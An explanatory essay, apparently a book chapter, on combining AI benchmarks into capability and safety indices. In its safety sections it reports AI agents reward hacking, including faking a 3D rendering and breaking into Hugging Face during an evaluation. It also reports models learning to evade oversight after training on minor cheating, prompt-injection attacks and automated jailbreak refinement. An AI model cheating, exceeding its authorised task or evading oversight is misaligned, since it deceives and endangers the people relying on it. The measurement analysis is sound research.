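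A benchmark may also lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found, according to Zhu, that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. Only 16% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests when comparing models. Combining benchmarks can't remove an error they share. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for well-known benchmarks, and that the ECI will then overestimate their models. If many developers do this on many benchmarks, the scores could rise together and yield one strong factor without an equal rise in general capability.

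### Benchmarks as voters

We can treat each benchmark as a voter that ranks the models, rather than look for a hidden quantity. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt developed this idea in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). If we combine only the rankings, Arrow's theorem applies, and a common failure is that adding a third model reverses the order of two others.

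Suppose three benchmarks rank model X above model Y, and two rank Y above X. X wins by three to two. Now somebody adds a weaker model, Z, and we give two points for each first place and one for each second place:

| Ranking | Number of benchmarks | Points for X | Points for Y | Points for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Y, Z, X | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

An index can move model Y ahead of model X even though no benchmark in it has changed its ranking of the two. Zhang and Hardt found that, in existing benchmarks that combine several tasks, the more the tasks' rankings of the models differed, the more sensitive the overall ranking was to changes that should not matter. This is a problem for index designers, because tasks that always rank models the same way add little information.

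The newer indices use the sizes of scores as well as their order, which lets them avoid the limits set by Arrow's theorem. In a weighted average of percentages, adding model Z doesn't change the scores of models X and Y. The scores are stable because the weights fix how many points on one benchmark count as much as one point on another, but Arrow's theorem doesn't provide a way to choose those weights. Elo ratings depend on comparisons with other models, so adding a model can change existing ratings. Artificial Analysis prevents this by freezing a model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model joins the index.

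The ECI is still open to a mild form of the problem. Epoch AI estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, so results for a new model can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and therefore the estimated capability of every model tested on it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a model's score may shift slightly even if its own data have not changed. Such a shift is reasonable if the new results improve the estimate of a single real quantity. If capability is several quantities, the shift may only reflect a change in the mix of models.

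### The case for a single index

Defenders of a single index can point out that individual benchmarks are useful for only a short time. GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On the much easier WinoGrande, o1 and o3 would both score close to 100%. No single benchmark can track progress from GPT-2 to the models of 2026. The ECI links benchmarks of different difficulty, so it can compare models "even if they were never evaluated on the same benchmarks", as Epoch AI wrote when it launched the index. A profile can't compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

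A single index can also predict results that were not used to build it. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. They fitted a relationship between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. They could run the same analysis with 18 individual benchmarks in place of the index, and the median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

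This is good evidence that the capability estimates reflect more than performance on the benchmarks used to produce them. It is weaker evidence that they measure a single quantity, because capability estimates and time horizons both rise with release date, and any two things that improve every year will be correlated across several years of models. Scores on individual benchmarks also rise with release date, so this trend alone can't explain why the index usually predicts time horizons better than they do. A harder test would be whether, among models released at about the same time, those with a higher ECI also have longer time horizons.

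## AI safety indices

Several organisations now publish scores for how safe AI models are, or how responsibly their developers behave. The word "safety" covers properties that have little in common. A safe model refuses to help someone build a chemical weapon, tells its user the truth about its own work, and doesn't go beyond the task its user authorised. A responsible developer protects employees who report dangers. A developer and its models can do well on any one of these and badly on the others, so anyone who combines them into one number has to decide how much each counts.

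### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence that the institute had collected by June 3, and each gave letter grades in the domains closest to their own field. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. These are the results from July 2026:

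| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
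| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so gaining a full grade in information sharing offsets losing one in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Within a domain, the experts choose their own weights. The current harms domain includes both the watermarking of AI-generated content and the military use of AI, and readers can't tell how each expert weighted one against the other, or whether two experts used the same weights.

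Converting the grades to numbers adds another choice. Neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, except for D- and F, which are worth 0.7 and 0. The institute therefore treats a fall from D- to F as about twice as large as any other one-step fall, just as the second labelling in our happiness survey made one step larger than the other.

Even so, part of the ranking doesn't depend on how the domains are weighted. OpenAI dominates Google DeepMind, because its grade is at least as high in every domain and higher in three. Google DeepMind dominates Meta. Anthropic's grades are at least as high as every other company's in all six domains, although the institute reports that OpenAI was slightly ahead in risk assessment, where both got a C+. The weights matter further down the table, where Meta is well ahead of Z.ai overall but Z.ai has the better grade for current harms.

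Changes over time are harder to interpret. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the winter and summer editions, missing a C+ by 0.02 points. In the same period, the institute added two indicators, one for military use and one for how companies respond to serious incidents, and a new expert joined the panel. OpenAI's practices may have worsened, or the index may have started to measure something that OpenAI was already doing badly.

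### Grades for chatbots

MLCommons, an association of companies and researchers that develops AI benchmarks, grades AI systems instead of companies. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its safety benchmark, which tests how a chatbot responds to users with harmful or self-destructive intentions. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, suicide, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. A group of AI models decides whether each response violates the rules.

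The overall score is the percentage of all 12,000 responses that violate the rules. MLCommons then compares it with the score of a reference system, which it derives from the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights:

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's rate |
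| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference system's rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference system's rate |

MLCommons uses the same number of prompts for every hazard, so every hazard has the same weight in the overall score. Instructions for making nerve gas and a false statement that damages a living person's reputation each count as one violation. If one chatbot gives 5 violating responses for each hazard, and another gives 60 for indiscriminate weapons and none for anything else, both score 0.5% overall and get the same overall grade. MLCommons also gives a separate grade for each hazard, which would show the difference between the two chatbots.

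MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists results for 15 systems, built on models from 2024. Four received a grade of Very Good, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet; eight received Good, including GPT-4o; two received Fair; one received Poor; and none received Excellent. The two Fair systems were Mistral models, and both rose to Good when a filter checked their outputs. The grade therefore applies to the whole system, including any filters, so the same model can have two grades.

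*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark, reports perfect scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but attributes them entirely to filters that blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Anyone who uses the models through the same service benefits from this filtering, but the scores give no evidence about how either model would respond to a prompt that got past the filters.

A chatbot that refused every request would violate none of MLCommons' rules, but it would be useless. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers generally measure safety by how often a model refuses harmful questions, and that some have begun to count helpfulness too, such as whether the model explains why it can't do what the user asked. Combining the two in one score requires another decision about how much helpfulness makes up for a given loss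 of safety.

### Cheating rates for agents

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself and keeps full control over what it publishes. The announcement presents the tracker's 17 benchmarks as separate tests, without an overall safety grade. One measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a weakness in how a task is checked instead of doing the task.

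According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward hacking rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures measure one property, cheating, in many settings, so nobody had to weigh it against privacy or weapons. But the same rate can describe very different behaviour. If every scenario counts equally, a model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has a rate of 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. A company could avoid the first model's problem by not giving it that kind of task, but the second model could cheat in any scenario.

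The incidents may also differ in seriousness, but a rate that counts each incident once gives them all equal weight. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the researcher Mantas Mazeika describes an agent that used an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. That is dishonest, but far less serious than OpenAI agents breaking into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

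Gray Swan argues that minor cheating is a warning sign. As TechRadar quotes it, a model that cheats when little is at stake "points to larger problems in settings where the stakes are higher". *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* provides some evidence for this. It reports that models trained on examples of fairly harmless cheating also became more likely to cheat in ways that required serious harm and avoiding oversight. The experiment shows that training a model on minor cheating can lead to worse cheating, but not that a model with a 4% rate of minor cheating is more likely to do something terrible than one with a 1% rate.

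Other organisations' cheating rates are not on the same scale. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives Claude Opus 5.5 an 11% probability of cheating and Grok 78%. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it leaves the authorised scope of a task or does something explicitly prohibited. An automated monitor looks for such cases and may miss some, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. Opus's higher rate on CheatBench's tasks therefore doesn't show that it became less honest. But Opus has a far lower rate than Grok in both CheatBench's and Gray Swan's results, and that agreement is better evidence than either percentage.

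Gray Swan's results also show that performance on one safety property may be a poor predictor of performance on another. Its prompt injection benchmark hides malicious instructions in material that a model has to read, such as a web page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best results, with attackers compromising them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Someone choosing among developers by each one's worst cheating rate would have ruled out Google.

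### Whether one hazard can make up for another

Suppose an office is choosing between two AI agents, S and T, and has tested how often each fails in three kinds of situation:

| | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Gives dangerous help | 1% | 5% |
| Lies to its user | 9% | 4% |
| Goes beyond its authorised task | 2% | 3% |
| Plain average | 4% | 4% |
| Average if lying counts ten times as much | 7.75% | 4.0% |
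| Average if dangerous help counts ten times as much | 1.75% | 4.75% |

The plain average ties the agents because S's better record on dangerous help and unauthorised actions exactly offsets its worse record on lying. If we give lying and unauthorised actions the same weight, S comes out safer when dangerous help counts for more than lying, and T when it counts for less. They tie only if all three failures are equally bad, which hardly anyone believes.

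Multiplying the rates instead of adding them doesn't avoid the problem. The geometric mean of the failure rates is 2.6% for S and 3.9% for T, so S looks safer. But the geometric mean of the success rates, calculated from the same data, is 95.9% for S and 96.0% for T, so T looks slightly safer. Worse, an agent that never failed in one respect would get a perfect geometric mean failure rate of 0%, however often it failed in the others.

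Offsetting makes sense when the failures cause the same kind of harm. Suppose the office uses its agent only for bookkeeping, where nobody asks for dangerous help. Each kind of situation comes up 1,000 times a month, and each lie or unauthorised action takes an hour to put right. Staff would then need 110 hours a month to correct S's failures and 70 to correct T's, so T is the better choice. We can add these failures together for the same reason that we could add phosphorus to a tenth of the nitrogen.

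The published indices don't contain enough information to calculate risk from a failure rate. We would also need to know how often people make each kind of request and what happens after the system complies. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, from risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. They did not design their list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm.

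Offsetting also faces moral objections. The person who benefits from an agent's honesty is usually not the person harmed when it helps a poisoner. To add the benefit and the harm, we have to compare one person's gain with another's loss, which is as hard here as it was for Ann and Bob. Many people also think no amount of convenience could make up for helping to cause a mass killing.

A practical objection to averaging across hazards is that attackers choose the system's weakest point and try again, so a low failure rate on the other hazards offers no protection against them. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary test in which software improved its prompts after each attempt, raising their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. An average can still describe the experience of ordinary users, who encounter hazards in roughly the proportions in which they arise.

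However, a complete ban on offsetting is also hard to accept. A third agent might give dangerous help 0.0010% of the time and lie 4% of the time, and an update might reduce the first rate to 0.0009% but increase the second to 90%. If avoiding dangerous help had lexical priority over avoiding lies, as Rawls gave liberty priority over opportunity, the update would make this agent safer. Most people would reject that conclusion, so they may accept some trade-offs once the dangerous failures are rare enough.

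### Minimum standards, worst categories and profiles

A minimum standard sets a limit for each hazard, and good results on other hazards can't make up for exceeding it. If the office allows at most 2% for dangerous help and 10% for the other two hazards, S passes and T fails. A 5% limit for every hazard reverses that result. The office still has to judge how serious each failure is, but it doesn't have to decide how many lies are as bad as one dangerous answer. It can then compare the agents that pass by average, cost or anything else it cares about. However, a tiny difference near the limit can decide whether an agent passes, and because test results are uncertain, that difference may not be real.

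The index could instead report only the worst category. S's worst rate is 9% and T's is 5%, so T would rank higher. MLCommons used a similar rule in v0.5 of its benchmark. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) explains that each system's overall grade was its lowest grade on any of seven hazards, to reduce the chance of overstating its safety. Five of the 13 models tested were graded high risk overall. Version 1.0 pools all the responses, so a system that does badly on one hazard can now raise its overall grade by doing well on others.

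The worst-category rule requires comparing categories, which the early version did with reference models. The reference failure rate was 0.3% for indiscriminate weapons and 3.0% for sex-related crimes. A model that failed 1.2% of the time on both would be rated high risk for weapons, at four times the reference rate, and moderate to low risk for sex-related crimes, at less than half the reference rate. These limits reflect how well existing models handled each hazard, so they would match the hazards' severity only by luck. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* suggests that extremely harmful categories, such as child abuse material, would probably need different thresholds.

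Publishing the whole profile avoids choosing one rule for everyone. The office can ignore the score for dangerous help if its agent only does bookkeeping, and a school can give it more weight. The Future of Life Institute and MLCommons both publish grades for each domain or hazard alongside an overall grade. But a profile doesn't remove the need for trade-offs. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, reports that in recent studies, training a model to improve in one area, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made it worse in others. If so, developers often have to choose between profiles like S and T, and few models will dominate their predecessors.

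### Safety scores that track capability

Even a single component of a safety index may not measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and gave each model a capability score, using the weighted combination of results that varied most across the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

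| Benchmark | What a higher score shows | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
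| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, the two main American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability or to the computing used in training. They call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

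The Brier score, which researchers often use to measure calibration, also depends on accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose model X is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model Y is always 85% confident and is right 95% of the time, so its confidence is off by 10 points. Its score is 0.95 × 0.15² + 0.05 × 0.85² ≈ 0.06. Y gets the better score because it is more accurate, although it is less well calibrated.

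A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A model that can't recognise a moral problem may cause harm by accident, so becoming more capable could make it safer in that respect. Someone can use ETHICS to find out which of two models makes fewer such mistakes, even if its scores track capability, but they need a different comparison to find out whether a developer has worked on safety beyond making its model more capable. Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with the second question, and recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

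Their results come from models that are now old, and later studies of how AI agents behave have found weaker connections. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily models choose harmful actions and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and results on misalignment among 21 models, but only −0.16 after adding 19 newer ones, though the uncertainty was large enough that the true correlation might not have changed. In a similar group, the correlation was 0.34 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Among models from the same company, the correlations varied in sign and averaged close to zero.

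These studies are compatible with the earlier finding, because they mostly tested behaviour, whereas ETHICS and TruthfulQA test knowledge. Ren and colleagues already found that scores on behavioural benchmarks, such as MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy, didn't rise with capability. The newer studies support the view that safe behaviour is one or more properties distinct from capability, and that an index can't estimate it from capability.

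### The case for a single grade

Ghosh and colleagues defend a single top-level grade because many people face a yes-or-no decision. A manager deciding whether to buy a chatbot, or a developer deciding whether to release one, may lack the expertise to interpret 12 hazard grades, which offer no protection if nobody reads them. People with a particular concern can still consult the detailed grades.

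A public grade also puts pressure on companies. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies took part in the Future of Life Institute's survey for the winter edition, which the institute called a first. Five also answered in 2026. The institute gives credit for answering, so some may have been trying to improve their grades, but the public got the information either way. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that he hopes Gray Swan's tracker will start a "race to the top".

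But companies can also respond to publicity about individual findings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put the companies' weakened commitments in its headline and their overall grades further down. Gray Swan's cheating rates attracted attention even though they weren't part of any overall grade. Pressure over a specific failure also gives a company less opportunity to compensate by improving something easier.

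A single grade is also easy to misapply. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the institute's scores don't certify how safely individual models perform, because they combine technical assessments with governance and transparency. The institute relies mainly on public information and can't independently verify what companies tell it. Anthropic's C+ is some evidence about how responsibly the company behaves, but we would learn more about our office's bookkeeping agent by testing how often it lies.

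A bad grade is more useful than a good one for the manager's yes-or-no decision. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* points out that such a test can show that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe, since the system may fail in ways nobody tested. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models had Good or Very Good grades in ordinary use, and that every model tested did worse when researchers tried to jailbreak it. A manager can reasonably reject a chatbot graded Poor at refusing simple harmful requests. If the grade is Very Good, the manager still has to find out how the chatbot handles an attacker and whether it is safe for the work it will do.
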